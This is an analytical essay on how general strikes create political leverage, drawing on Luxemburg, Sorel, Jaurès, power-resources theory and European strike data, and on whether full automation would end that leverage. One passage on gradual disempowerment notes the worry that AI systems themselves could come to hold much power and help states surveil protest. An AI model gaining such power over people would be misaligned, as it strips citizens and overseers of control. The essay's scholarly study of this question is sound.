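# The general strike as labor leverage and its loss under full automation

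## How stopping work becomes political power

A general strike is a stoppage of work by a large share of the workforce across many industries in a city, region or country. William Benbow, an English shoemaker and radical, proposed one in an 1832 pamphlet. During his month-long "national holiday", workers would live first on their savings and then on forced contributions from the rich. Ten years later a strike that began in the Staffordshire coal mines spread across much of Britain, and by 1905 workers in Belgium and Russia had stopped work on a similar scale to press for the vote and for civil rights. Those were also political strikes, meaning strikes that make demands of the government rather than an employer. A general strike need not be political, since a whole town can strike over wages, and a political strike can involve a single trade opposing a law.

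A newer question is whether people could still exert this kind of pressure if nobody needed their work. Full automation means that machines do every task that production and government need, at lower cost than people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in "The Intelligence Curse" (2025) that powerful actors would then lose their incentive to invest in people. Judging that claim requires knowing how a stoppage produces political power, and theorists of the strike disagree about this.

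### Output and support

Leverage is the ability to win a concession by making refusal worse for the other side than agreement. A strike can create it by stopping output. Suppose a government loses an amount d for each day that work stops, expects the strike to last T days, and would lose C by granting the demand. It does better to concede once d × T is greater than C. Strikers can raise d by stopping work that matters more, or T by staying out longer. The government can lower d × T by finding replacements, drawing on stocks or waiting for the strikers to go hungry. This comparison leaves out a good deal, above all what other groups of workers would learn from a concession. But if machines do the work, d is close to zero, and a strike of any length causes the government almost no loss.

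A strike can also work by showing how many people support a demand and how much they will give up for it. A government may take this as a sign that it will lose votes, face disorder or find that soldiers will not obey. An article in Social Europe reports that governments do lose votes after general strikes. A one-day stoppage can have this effect even though it is far too short to do much economic damage. Work still plays a part, because strikers show they are serious by losing pay and risking their jobs. People without jobs could march, but with no wages to give up, they would have to show their commitment some other way.

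### Engels's objection and the Russian strikes

In 1873, Friedrich Engels argued against the general strike proposed by followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin in Spain. As he described their plan, all the workers of a country would stop work one morning, and within about four weeks the ruling class would either submit or attack, which would give the workers the right to fight back and overthrow it. Engels replied that workers would need a perfect organization and a full strike fund to hold out that long, as the Bakuninists themselves admitted. He argued that no government would let such a fund grow, and that workers who had both would be strong enough to take power without a general strike. Rosa Luxemburg quotes the passage in *The Mass Strike* (1906), presents the argument as a dilemma, and says it had been the socialists' standard reply to the anarchists for a quarter of a century.

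Luxemburg, a Polish-German socialist, answered with examples. In May 1896 the textile employers of St. Petersburg made their workers take three days off for the coronation of Nicholas II and refused to pay them for it. About three hundred workers met in a park and drew up demands, and within a week 40,000 spinners and weavers were on strike, with no organization or strike fund. The authorities arrested about a thousand people and broke the strike, but the workers struck again the following January and won a law limiting the working day to eleven hours throughout Russia.

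In January 1905 the Putilov works in St. Petersburg dismissed two men for belonging to a legal, police-sponsored union. All 12,000 Putilov workers walked out, and within days 140,000 people in the city were on strike. On January 22 some 200,000 marched to the Tsar's palace, where soldiers massacred many of them, and strikes broke out across the empire. The printers' union, the first in the city, grew directly out of the January movement, and forty more unions appeared in October and November. In Luxemburg's view, mass strikes produced the organization that Engels had thought they required.

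She is less convincing on money. In a revolution, she wrote, people become so devoted to the cause that they stop counting the cost, and calculating strike pay is like emptying the ocean with a tumbler. But Georges Sorel, in *Reflections on Violence* (1908), cites a Paris newspaper that attributed the end of the great strike of October 1905 to the workers' hunger, though he warned that outsiders knew little about those events. If the newspaper was right, workers who can form a union during a strike still cannot improvise a food supply, and Engels was right about how long they could last.

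Engels had also assumed that well-organized workers could use political rights, which would serve them better than a general strike. The Russian strikers Luxemburg described had no such rights and were striking to win them. Their strike opened the way to ordinary politics rather than replacing it.

### How a dispute over pay becomes a revolt

Luxemburg used "mass strike" to mean a wave of linked economic and political strikes that grows out of a historical situation rather than being called according to a plan. In Kiev in July 1903, for example, the state's response turned an economic dispute with an employer into a conflict with the state. Workers in the railway workshops struck over pay and conditions, and the foundrymen followed the next day. The authorities then arrested two of the railwaymen's delegates. The strikers sat down on the track with their wives and children to keep the trains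 from leaving. Troops fired into the crowd and killed thirty to forty people, and the whole town struck the same day.

After the political high point, the movement turns from political to economic demands. The general strikes of January and February 1905 broke up into hundreds of local disputes. Luxemburg thought these disputes strengthened the movement, though many socialists saw them as decay. People whom the massacre had roused against the Tsar now noticed how badly they lived, and fought fines, piece rates and brutal foremen. In Warsaw, workers at twenty-two metal factories won a nine-hour day and a 25 percent raise after four to five weeks. These smaller fights kept workers organized and ready through the quiet months, and the next political strike grew out of one of them.

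Luxemburg argued that workplace disputes grow into a mass strike only when the social order is already unstable. She pointed out that German employers punished union members and fought over wages every day, yet none of those disputes set off a national movement. In her view, revolution produces the mass strike rather than the other way around.

A party can arrange a demonstration strike, a short stoppage on a fixed date, as the Social Democrats did in Warsaw on May 1, 1905. But no committee can order what Rosa Luxemburg called a fighting strike, because it depends on how people in dozens of trades and towns react to events, which no leadership can work out in advance. In Nikolaev in 1903, the local committee wanted to wait until the garrison had left for maneuvers, but the workers struck anyway. In August 1906, the party's central committee called a mass strike over the dissolution of the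 Duma, Russia's new parliament, and the workers did not follow.

Luxemburg was arguing against German officials who wanted to run strikes from an office, and she chose her emphasis to support that argument. She concedes that the party successfully called strikes in Baku, Warsaw, Lodz and St. Petersburg, mostly within a single town and once the revolution was under way. Still, it seems unlikely that anyone planned the growth from two dismissals to 140,000 strikers.

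Her history also includes a case relevant to automation. In Batum in 1902, during a slump, the government tried to send about four hundred "superfluous" oil workers back to their home districts. The protest ended in a massacre and a political trial, and demonstrations followed in other towns. Workers who were no longer needed could start a movement, but it spread through workers whom employers still needed, and under full automation there would be none.

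### Sorel's myth

Georges Sorel, who wrote in support of the French syndicalists, thought it mattered little whether a general strike ever took place. The syndicalists were unionists who hoped to end capitalism through strikes and without political parties. Sorel called the general strike a myth, meaning a set of images that expresses a group's will to act and calls up at once everything its members feel about their struggle. He compared it to the first Christians' belief that Christ would return within a generation, which shaped Christian thought even though it proved wrong. Sorel believed that workers who see every small walkout as a rehearsal for the general strike will not settle for social peace.

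Georges Sorel contrasted myth with utopia. A utopia is a theorist's model of a better society, and readers can examine its parts one by one, compare them with real institutions and fit them into future laws. His example was free-market economics. Critics can refute a utopia by showing that it would not work, but they cannot refute a myth, because it is not a prediction.

Sorel distinguished two kinds of general strike. The proletarian general strike aims to abolish both employers and the state. In the political general strike, party leaders direct the unions for their own ends, and success puts new politicians in the existing offices. He thought the Belgian strike for wider suffrage had succeeded because the ministry wanted the reform and welcomed the pressure. A later attempt failed when the ministry was unwilling. Sorel used "force" to mean what a minority uses to impose a social order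 and govern it, and "violence" to mean what tends to destroy that order, even without much bloodshed.

Sorel's account is not a theory of bargaining, because bargaining requires a demand and a point at which strikers would go back to work. His strikers have neither, so the sum given earlier has no C in their case. He praised their "indifference to the material profits of conquest" and noted that believers in the general strike regard even the most popular reforms as bourgeois.

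Sorel's argument would therefore survive the loss of leverage, at least on its own terms. Workers draw the images of the myth from strikes they have lived through, and Sorel expected the struggle to train them as producers able to run a workshop without masters. Full automation would instead damage the argument by taking away both the strikes and the workshop. The Christian example suggests that a myth can outlast the conditions that produced it, but Sorel gives no way to tell for how long.

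His evidence that the idea moves workers is thin. It comes from militants, whose testimony on this point he declares irrefutable, and he counts the hostility of parliamentary socialists as further confirmation. A successful strike gives little support to a theory that no failed strike could count against.

### Jaurès's three conditions

Jean Jaurès, the parliamentary socialist whom Sorel ridicules throughout his book, did think in terms of demands and concessions. In *The General Strike and Revolution*, Jaurès (1906) begins by making the general strike more practicable, arguing that not everyone has to stop work. It is enough if the trades that dominate production stop together: railwaymen, miners, dockers, textile workers, and builders in the large cities. Some of these trades sit at chokepoints, where a few workers can halt a much larger flow of output.

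Jaurès argued that a general strike is useful on three conditions. The workers must care deeply about its object, which in practice means a definite reform such as the eight-hour day or a pension. A large part of the public must already accept that the object is just. And the strike must look like a wider use of the legal right to strike, not like cover for an insurrection. The second condition matters most, because a general strike disrupts the lives of people who have no part in the dispute. If propaganda has prepared them, they blame the owners and the authorities; if not, they turn on the strikers. For Jaurès, public support therefore determines which side the disruption hurts politically.

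He denied that a strike could bring down capitalism, arguing that a society whose existence is at stake will put up with almost any stoppage. In 1793 France sent 1.5 million of its 25 million people to the frontiers, fought a civil war and suffered a poor harvest, yet the new order survived. In 1870–71 an enemy occupied a third of the country, and recovery began as soon as peace came. During a general strike, the strikers would be holding mines and factories that produced nothing.

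Yet he took the threat seriously, because he saw the workers as a class "for which no substitute can be found". "If it stops, then everything stops," he wrote. That was fairly obvious in his day, but under full automation a substitute would exist, and the part of his theory that depends on stopping output would no longer hold. Public opinion could still matter, though a stoppage would no longer force the public to take sides.

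### Winning through parliament

Jaurès wanted workers to win a legal majority and keep the strike in reserve. In the 1970s the Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi developed a similar idea into power-resources theory. According to this theory, policy, above all the welfare state, reflects how much organized power workers have relative to employers. Owners have capital, while each worker has only labor, which gives little power until workers combine in unions and vote for the same party. Where the unions and the party are both strong, workers can win through parliament what they would otherwise have to strike for, so a country with few strikes may have a very powerful labor movement.

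Gøsta Esping-Andersen, a Danish sociologist, developed the theory in *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990). He used "decommodification", the degree to which people can maintain an acceptable standard of living without selling their labor, to measure what workers had won. He also argued that the outcome depended heavily on labor's allies, at first farmers and later the middle class, and not just on labor's own strength.

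Sweden was Korpi's central case. It had one of the highest rates of industrial conflict anywhere in the 1920s and almost no strikes by the early postwar years, while the unions grew and the Social Democrats rose to power. VoxEU's *Strikes and local politics* reports a closer test by Molinder, Enflo and Karlsson, who followed 103 Swedish towns from 1919 to 1938. On its own, having ten percentage points more of the population in a union raised strike intensity by over 3 percent a year. When a Social Democrat replaced a Conservative as council chair, strikes fell, but only in towns where the unions were strong, which fits Korpi's argument well.

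Spending per head on schools, health care and poor relief did not change significantly after a Social Democratic takeover, which fits his argument less well. The unions were not visibly giving up strikes in exchange for local benefits. The researchers suggest that the party needed labor peace to attract middle-class voters, and that chairs from the union movement could secure it more easily. More than 70 percent of the Social Democratic chairs had working-class backgrounds, and almost 80 percent of those were union members. However, any national concessions the unions gained would not show up in a town budget.

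Access to parliament has not ended political strikes either. Kelly, Hamann and Johnston found that unions across Western Europe have called more general strikes against governments since 1980, while economic strikes have declined. They argue that theories of economic strikes explain these general strikes poorly, and they turn to political variables instead.

A rival school credits employers and cross-class alliances with much of the welfare state. Korpi, in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States* (2006), replied that employers had often opposed its expansion. The two accounts imply different effects of automation. If employers backed social insurance because they wanted skilled and willing workers, they would lose that reason once machines replaced those workers. But if organized voters won it against employers' resistance, they would still have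 at least their votes.

### Four kinds of worker power

Korpi used the idea of "power resources" to explain why countries have different policies. Later scholars borrowed the name for a method of working out what a particular group of workers can use in a particular fight. The American sociologists Erik Olin Wright and Beverly Silver supplied its first two terms, structural and associational power, in 2000 and 2003. *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) lists four types of power, and *Power resource theory revisited* (Refslund and Arnholtz) lists five.

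| Kind of power | Where it comes from | How workers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Their place in production and in the labor market | Strikes, go-slows, changing jobs |
| Associational | Organization in unions, works councils and parties | Coordinated action, strike funds, elections |
| Institutional | Rights and procedures fixed in law or agreement | Collective bargaining, legal claims |
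| Societal | Allies and public argument | Coalitions, campaigns over what is fair |

Workers have structural power even before they organize. It takes two forms, and full automation would end both. Workplace bargaining power is the ability to interrupt production, and it is greatest where production is so tightly integrated that one stoppage halts work far beyond the plant. Marketplace bargaining power comes from scarce skills and low unemployment, which let workers leave for a better job.

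Associational power depends heavily, but not completely, on structural power. Schmalz and colleagues describe it as pooling the power workers already have, and argue that it can compensate for weak structural power but not fully replace it. A union whose members could not disrupt anything by striking would have little power to pool, and it would lose dues if they lost their wages. A workers' party depends less on structural power because its supporters can vote whether or not they have jobs.

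Institutional power rests on labor rights established in the past, which can keep protecting workers after their structural and associational power has weakened. But a right to strike is of little use to people whose strike would disrupt nothing, and a legislature can repeal it.

Societal power depends least on a place in production. Workers who could not stop much production have won disputes by appealing to shared values and finding allies. Schmalz and colleagues also describe "logistical power", the blocking of roads and transport routes. They group it with structural power, although people who earn no wage can use it. Self-employed minibus and motorcycle-taxi drivers in Uganda have used it. People without jobs could still disrupt an automated economy by blocking routes, but they would be obstructing other people's property rather than withholding their own labor, and the right to strike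 would not cover them.

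## What general strikes have achieved

Belgian workers held general strikes for the vote in 1893 and 1902, and only the first succeeded. It won universal male suffrage with plural voting, which gave some men more than one vote and left the wealthy with a disproportionate share of power. The larger strike of April 1902 aimed to end plural voting. Twelve workers and a policeman died. Parliament refused to reopen the question, and the Belgian Workers' Party called the strike off after ten days.

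The larger strike failed, so size alone cannot explain the outcomes. Sorel thought the ministry had wanted the first reform and opposed the second. Another likely reason is that the second demand required a larger concession. In 1893 parliament could give every man a vote and still leave the wealthy with much of their advantage, which the strikers of 1902 wanted to remove. The second strike also began badly. Coal miners in Wallonia, angry about their living conditions, walked out before the party was ready, and its reluctant leaders declared a general strike because they feared losing control. There was violence from the start, and anarchists who hoped for a revolution joined in, so the strike looked like an insurrection, which Jaurès had warned a general strike must not do.

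A third strike in 1913 won a promise of reform, but the First World War intervened and plural voting lasted until 1919. Whether the strikes of 1902 and 1913 count as failures therefore depends on how long after them the outcome is judged. Anyone who compiles statistics on strikes has to choose such a cutoff.

### How often governments give way

In *Unions against governments*, Kelly, Hamann and Johnston (2013) counted 72 general strikes and 12 threats of one in sixteen Western European countries between 1980 and 2006. They included only national strikes that spanned many industries and were aimed at the government, which leaves out regional strikes and disputes between public employees and the state as their employer. Greece accounted for 34 of the 84 strikes and threats, while Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom had none.

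In *Striking Concessions from Governments*, Hamann, Johnston and Kelly (2013) analyzed 75 general strikes from 1980 to 2009 and found that governments made concessions after more than 40 percent of them. They used logistic regression to estimate how different factors changed the odds of a concession. Coalition governments were more likely to make concessions. Governments led by center or Christian Democratic parties were also more likely to do so than those led by social democratic or conservative parties.

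Writing for Good Authority in early 2017, the three reported that the success rate rose from 31 percent in the 1980s to 42 percent in the 2000s, even as unions lost members. A strike over state pensions had a 75 percent chance of winning a concession, and one over social insurance 87 percent, but a strike against labor law reform had only a 12 percent chance. Pensions and social insurance affect everyone, whereas labor law mostly affects union members and people with secure contracts.

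Governments conceded more often in countries where general strikes were rare. They conceded 89 percent of the time in countries with fewer than five general strikes over the three decades, and 33 percent of the time in countries with more than five. The researchers suggest "protest fatigue" as an explanation. Unions that rarely strike may also wait until they think they can win.

Johnston, Hamann and Kelly report that general strikes succeeded much less often after the 2008 financial crisis. Hamann, Johnston and Kelly (2014) found in *Political Exchange between Trade Unions and Governments in an Age of Austerity* that 15 percent of general strikes in the 1980s concerned austerity, compared with 72 percent between 2008 and 2012. Several southern European governments had promised their lenders cuts in return for a bailout. Conceding to strikers could put those loans at risk, so governments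 had far more to lose by conceding than before.

These success rates count a strike as successful if the government changed or dropped the proposal that prompted it, so a small amendment can count as much as a full withdrawal. Portugal's government changed part of an austerity package after a general strike in November 2011, while Greece's government reversed its closure of the state broadcaster after one in June 2013. A minister who expects a strike can also add extra cuts to a bill to give them up later. Most of these strikes opposed a reform, so winning usually meant keeping what people already had, whereas the Belgian strikers of 1893 won something new.

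The 40 percent figure also lacks a comparison group. Governments amend unpopular bills even without strikes, so nobody knows how many of these concessions they would have made anyway.

### Strong unions rarely need to strike

A concession rate leaves out every dispute that ended without a strike, and some of those were the unions' biggest successes. In *Union Density and Political Strikes*, Lindvall (2013) studied sixteen Western European countries from 1980 to 2008 and found political strikes in 40 of the 464 country-years. He compared these strikes with union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, while controlling for unemployment, the electoral system, the parties in government and other factors.

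Political strikes were most common at moderate union density, with a peak at 35 to 40 percent. In Lindvall's model, the chance of a political strike in a given year is 4 percent at the French average density of 11 percent, 15 percent at the Italian average of 39 percent, and 1 percent at the Danish average of 76 percent. Denmark, Finland and Sweden, the three countries with average density above 70 percent, had no political strikes.

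In Lindvall's explanation, weak unions avoid striking because they would lose, and strong unions have no need to strike because governments compromise with them first. When a union is moderately strong, the two sides can easily misjudge each other's strength. The union also has reason to distrust the government's promises, because it may be too weak to enforce them later.

In the mid-1990s the Danish government wanted stricter conditions and time limits on unemployment benefits. The unions agreed in return for heavy spending on programs to get people back into work. That spending would take many years, but the unions expected to stay strong enough to hold the government to it. In Belgium, where unions were weaker, talks on a similar reform failed in 2004, and widespread protests followed.

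If Lindvall is right, a rise in general strikes can be a sign that unions are weakening. Average union density in his sixteen countries fell from 49 percent in 1980 to 35 percent in 2008, the level where strikes are most likely. In Austria, Italy and Portugal, most political strikes came after density had dropped to between 30 and 40 percent. A further fall in density should eventually make such strikes rarer.

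Lindvall acknowledges that union density is only a rough measure of strength. French unions have few members but hold strategic positions in the public sector and can mobilize many nonmembers. Kelly and colleagues found no link between density and general strikes, although Lindvall points out that they did not test for a curved relationship. They did find that the odds of a strike were four to five times higher when a government legislated without the unions, which fits Lindvall's view that strikes happen when bargaining breaks down.

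### Unions against authoritarian governments

Organized labor was critical to the transition to democracy in Brazil, Spain, Poland, South Africa, South Korea and Uruguay in the twentieth century. *Striking it Free?* (Butcher, Gray and Mitchell, 2018) used data on national trade unions to test whether their participation helps civil resistance campaigns more generally. These campaigns are organized, mainly nonviolent movements against a government. Those with union participation were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail, and more likely to lead to democracy. Larger campaigns also succeeded more often in the short term, but size had no clear relationship with failure or later democracy.

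The researchers' explanation is that union members give a campaign leverage because the state partly depends on their networks, and that strong local branches help the campaign survive repression. But union leaders may prefer to join campaigns that already look likely to win. A union can also take part in a campaign without calling a general strike, so the result is only indirect evidence about strikes.

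Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026), in *Labor Unions Are Not the "Bulwark of Democracy"*, argue that unions in rich democracies can no longer be relied on for this because their membership has fallen too far. In the United States, the share of private-sector workers in unions fell from roughly 35 percent in the mid-twentieth century to under 6 percent, and the share of all workers in unions is about 10 percent. In Germany and the Netherlands, the overall share is well below 20 percent. Even in the Nordic countries, it is below its peak.

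Ahlquist and Ntounias first asked whether strong unions keep antidemocratic parties from winning votes. Across the most recent parliamentary elections in 34 European countries, they found essentially no correlation between union density and the vote for anti-establishment parties. The share of workers covered by union contracts made no difference either. The results were similar under other definitions of an antidemocratic party and in comparisons within countries over time.

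Surveys of individual voters also support this. In the 2024 US election, 55 percent of union members without a college degree who voted for a major party chose Donald Trump, compared with 54 percent of similar nonmembers. In Germany in 2025, blue-collar union members voted for the far-right AfD at a higher rate than other blue-collar workers, although union leaders had campaigned against it.

The two researchers then examined eleven cases since 2000 of democratic backsliding, in which an elected government weakens courts, rights and other checks to stay in power. The cases were Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Greece, Hungary, India, Israel, Mexico, Poland, Turkey and the United States. They used ratings by country experts from the Varieties of Democracy project. There was no case in which a majority of the experts named unions as major opponents of the government, and in Poland and Mexico a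 majority named them as supporters.

This measure is fairly crude, because the experts rated "urban working classes, including labor unions" as one group, and as few as three of them rated some countries in some years. It also cannot show what a general strike would have done if unions had called one. Still, the experts would probably have noticed if unions had led the resistance in several of these countries.

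Union leaders have a reason to hold back, because a government willing to break democratic norms can also take away the legal privileges that weak unions depend on, such as seats on company boards or a role in running unemployment insurance. But holding back may not protect them. Germany's main union federation helped organize the general strike that saved the Weimar Republic in 1920. In 1933 it declared itself neutral and joined the Nazis' workers' parades. The day after the parades, stormtroopers seized its offices and arrested its leaders.

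South Korea is the main recent counterexample. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and within hours the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions was organizing a general strike with political parties and civic groups. Ahlquist and Ntounias credit this coalition with defeating the attempt. But the National Assembly voted to end martial law that night, before a stoppage could have reduced output much. If the strike call helped, it probably did so by showing how many people were ready to resist.

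Ahlquist and Ntounias note that the confederation has deep roots in key industries and a tradition of independence from the state. They also suggest that unions find it easier to mobilize against a sudden and obvious attack. Democratic backsliding usually happens through a series of legal changes, none of which is an obvious occasion for a strike.

### Lost output or lost votes

Modern general strikes are usually short. Greek unions struck for one day in October 1985 over a pay freeze and for another day that December, and Spain's general strikes of March and November 2012 each lasted a day. Kelly and colleagues warn that figures for days lost in large strikes are extremely unreliable, so good statistics on length are hard to find.

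A one-day strike can reduce annual output only slightly. In a country with 250 working days a year, a one-day stoppage by every worker would cut annual production by about 0.4 percent. Real strikes stop much less work than that. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that electricity use fell by 22 percent during Spain's general strike in 2002 and by 16 percent during the one in 2010. Turnout is harder to establish. In 2010 the unions put it at 70 percent, while employers reported 3 percent in finance and 10 percent in construction.

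Firms can later make up much of what they lose during a strike. Three weeks of strikes in France in late 1995 took only 0.2 percentage points off growth that quarter, according to The Conversation. Yet the prime minister, Alain Juppé, dropped his plan to change public-sector pensions.

Investors seem to lose a good deal in general strikes. Wisniewski, Lambe and Dias (2020) found in *The Influence of General Strikes against Government on Stock Market Behavior* that share indices in a sample of 76 countries fell by about 6 percent in dollar terms when a general strike occurred. One day's lost production is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Investors may expect further unrest or a change of policy, and the crisis that caused the strike may also have pushed prices down.

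Governments lose enough votes after a general strike to worry them. *The electoral effects of general strikes in Western Europe* (Hamann, Johnston and Kelly, 2016) covers elections in sixteen countries from 1980 to 2012. Governments that cut welfare lost votes. They lost roughly twice as many if unions had held a general strike during their term, and almost none if they had reached an agreement with the unions. The researchers think a strike shows voters whom to blame. Governments lost an average of 1.5 percentage points at the next election after a strike a quarter of the way through their term, and 4.6 points after one three-quarters of the way through.

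Some of that loss may come from the policy itself, since unions choose to strike over cuts that are already unpopular. The researchers controlled for economic and fiscal conditions, but public anger before the strike is hard to control for fully.

Strikes over pensions succeed about six times as often as strikes over labor law, which is better evidence that votes matter. A one-day stoppage does about the same damage over either issue, unless far more people join the strikes over pensions. If governments were mainly worried about output, the two kinds of strike should therefore succeed about equally often. The difference makes sense if governments are thinking about voters.

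In *Should governments worry about general strikes?* (Social Europe, 2021), Johnston, Hamann and Field describe a study of Spain from 1986 to 2015. General strikes reduced the share of people who intended to vote for a governing Socialist party by roughly 2.7 percent, but had no effect on support for conservative governments. Across Western Europe, social democrats nevertheless concede less often than center and Christian Democratic parties do, which suggests that fear of losing votes doesn't fully explain why governments concede.

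Lost output may also matter as a threat. Unions that can stop a country for a day might be able to stop it for a week, and a government may concede rather than risk a longer strike. But most of the evidence suggests expected votes matter more than the output lost on the day.

That creates a problem for unions, because the governments they can hurt most are often the ones closest to them. In October 2026, Spain's two largest union confederations backed a tenants' union's call for a general strike over housing, according to Palacios's *Spain faces first general strike in 14 years on 11 November* (2026). The country was short of about 750,000 homes. The unions chose a date two days before the official election campaign began, according to Catalan News' *Unions call general strike for November 11 over housing and wages* (2026).

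Progressive International, a campaigning organization, reported in *Millions of Workers Shut Down Spain With First General Strike* (2026) that millions of people took part in the strike, relying on union figures. Unions claimed turnouts of 90 percent among dockworkers and autoworkers and 38 percent in health care and social services, and said electricity demand had fallen by 10 percent. The Socialist-led government could promise new housing laws, but with an election less than three weeks away, it had little time to pass any.

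In the November 29 election, the Socialists lost ground, the parties to their left collapsed, and the conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox together won a majority, according to Europa Press' *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox* (2026). A housing crisis bad enough to cause the first general strike in 14 years would have hurt the government anyway, so the result does not show how many votes the strike moved. If it did move votes, it may have helped elect a conservative government, and past experience in Spain suggests such a government will have less to fear from the next strike.

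## The argument that full automation ends this power

Every strike described so far took place in an economy that needed the strikers back at work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, ask what would happen to ordinary people if that stopped being true. Their argument has five steps:

1. Powerful actors, such as states and companies, invest in people for two reasons. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten an actor's hold on power by voting or rebelling.
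2. If AI does all work better and more cheaply than people, spending on schools, wages and welfare no longer brings a return.
3. The same AI makes people less of a threat, because it gives states better surveillance and automated weapons.
4. In the long run powerful actors follow their incentives, because competitors overtake those that do not.
5. Powerful actors will therefore stop investing in people unless something changes their incentives.

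Drago and Laine support the claim about competition with examples from history, including one from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite held power. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist such pressures for a long time. The example gives little idea of how quickly a modern state would abandon its people.

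*The Intelligence Curse* calls labor most people's "main lever of power" and argues that citizens can remove their leaders because leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people". The book never mentions strikes, and it mentions unions only once, as one of several pressures that could slow companies' adoption of AI. In a Time essay a month later, *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* (2025), Drago and Laine wrote that workers had won higher wages and the 40-hour week because the economy depended on them.

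Applying this to the general strike takes a short inference. If nobody needs a group's labor, the group cannot threaten anyone by withholding it. The argument applies to structural power, but not to strikes that work by making a government lose votes, as most modern general strikes seem to.

An online essay, *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, applies the argument to strikes. It says truck drivers can halt an economy by striking, but a strike by every podcaster in the world would have no effect. According to the essay, a group has power if it can coordinate and can either fight or withhold work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered to coordinate. People in an automated economy might coordinate easily but have no work to withhold.

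Workers could keep their jobs and still lose their leverage. The economist Alex Imas expects employment to shift to work that customers want a human to do, such as care, teaching, hospitality and the arts. These jobs might be pleasant and well paid, but the essay argues that strikes in them would not threaten the state. That seems right for craft brewers but less so for nurses, whose strike would alarm the public. Even nurses would have less leverage if a hospital could use machines during a strike.

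### A state that needs less cooperation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep the economy and the state working for them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly by being needed. AI would weaken both kinds of influence. Unions would lose leverage because employers could use AI instead of their members, and governments would depend less on citizens for taxes, administration and defense.

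A government's dependence on soldiers and police matters especially in a general strike. It cannot antagonize its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, too much, and individual officers can refuse orders. Automated forces would remove these restraints. AI could also help a government predict unrest and stop it early. For both reasons, Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to become less effective.

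Workers could lose the ability to organize a general strike while the economy still depends on them. A government could use AI to find and arrest strike organizers long before machines could do the strikers' jobs.

In this account, power can be lost without anyone planning it. Companies replace workers to keep up with competitors, then use their profits to influence policy and public opinion. The state collects more of its revenue from those companies and has less reason to resist them. Elections might continue while AI systems draft laws, advise politicians and carry out decisions. Drago and Laine worry mainly about the people who control AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI systems themselves will end up with much of the power.

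In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a similar breakdown of the mutual dependence between elites and workers, but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences. He adds that AI companies could carry out the equivalent of a national strike by cutting a country off from systems it relies on. The power to withhold something essential would then belong to companies instead of workers.

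### How fast leverage would disappear

The strikers' leverage depends heavily on how tasks fit together. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a day, the strikers' demand would cost the government 300 units, and the strikers can hold out for 20 days. The government does better to concede if the strike would cost it more than 300 units in total, or 15 a day.

If total output is the sum of what each task produces, the machines keep producing their share during a strike. With 20 percent of tasks automated, a total strike reduces output by 80 units a day, far too much for the government to ignore. With 95 percent automated, the loss is 5 units a day, or 100 over the whole strike, and the government can wait. The strikers have no leverage once more than 85 percent of tasks are automated.

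If every task is essential, stopping any one of them halts all production. A strike therefore reduces output by the full 100 units a day as long as people still do at least one task. Once machines take over the last human task, a strike no longer reduces output.

Most economies probably fall somewhere between these cases. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, use a formula that can represent such a case, although they designed it to study how automation pays for itself. Leaving out a term for AI that makes workers more productive, their formula for the combined contribution of people and machines is:

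M = [(1 − β)L^ρ + βΛ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here β is the share of tasks that machines do, L is human labor, Λ is artificial labor, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, is higher when one kind of labor can more easily replace the other. Suppose ρ is 0.5, L and Λ both equal 1, and output is proportional to M. In a total strike, L falls to 0 and M falls from 1 to β², so the economy loses 1 − β² of its output. Under these assumptions, strikers keep their leverage until machines do about 92 percent of tasks.

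| Share of tasks automated | Daily cost if tasks add up | Daily cost if machines partly replace people | Daily cost if every task is essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 96 | 100 |
| 85% | 15 | 28 | 100 |
| 95% | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all three cases, the leverage strikers get from lost output reaches zero at full automation, but it may fall steadily or stay high until the end. The size of the demand also matters. If conceding cost the government 50 units instead of 300, it would still do better to concede at 95 percent automation, even if total output were just the sum of what each task produced.

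When every task is essential, the last few workers can stop the whole economy. They would have great power, but they might use it to raise their own pay, and the government would have a strong reason to automate their jobs next. Edhan and Hellman find something similar for incomes. In their model, a job still needs a worker as long as any of its core tasks does. Near full automation, total labor income can shrink because fewer such jobs remain, even while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

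### The resource curse

Nobody has observed a fully automated economy, so Drago and Laine look to rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Resource-rich countries tend to have slower growth, more poverty and worse government than countries with more varied economies, a pattern called the resource curse. Drago and Laine attribute much of it to incentives. A government that can sell oil needs enough workers to get it to port, but it has little reason to educate everyone else or bargain with them over taxes.

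Proponents of this argument expect AI to produce a stronger version of the resource curse seen in oil states. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to serve as officials and soldiers. AI would keep improving and could replace them too.

Some of the examples used to support this argument are weak. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, and nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But those minerals are still in the ground, and the country has been through long wars, so its poverty is little evidence of what governments do with steady resource income.

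A better test compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine take this comparison from Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2024). Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, when long-serving autocrats took power, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

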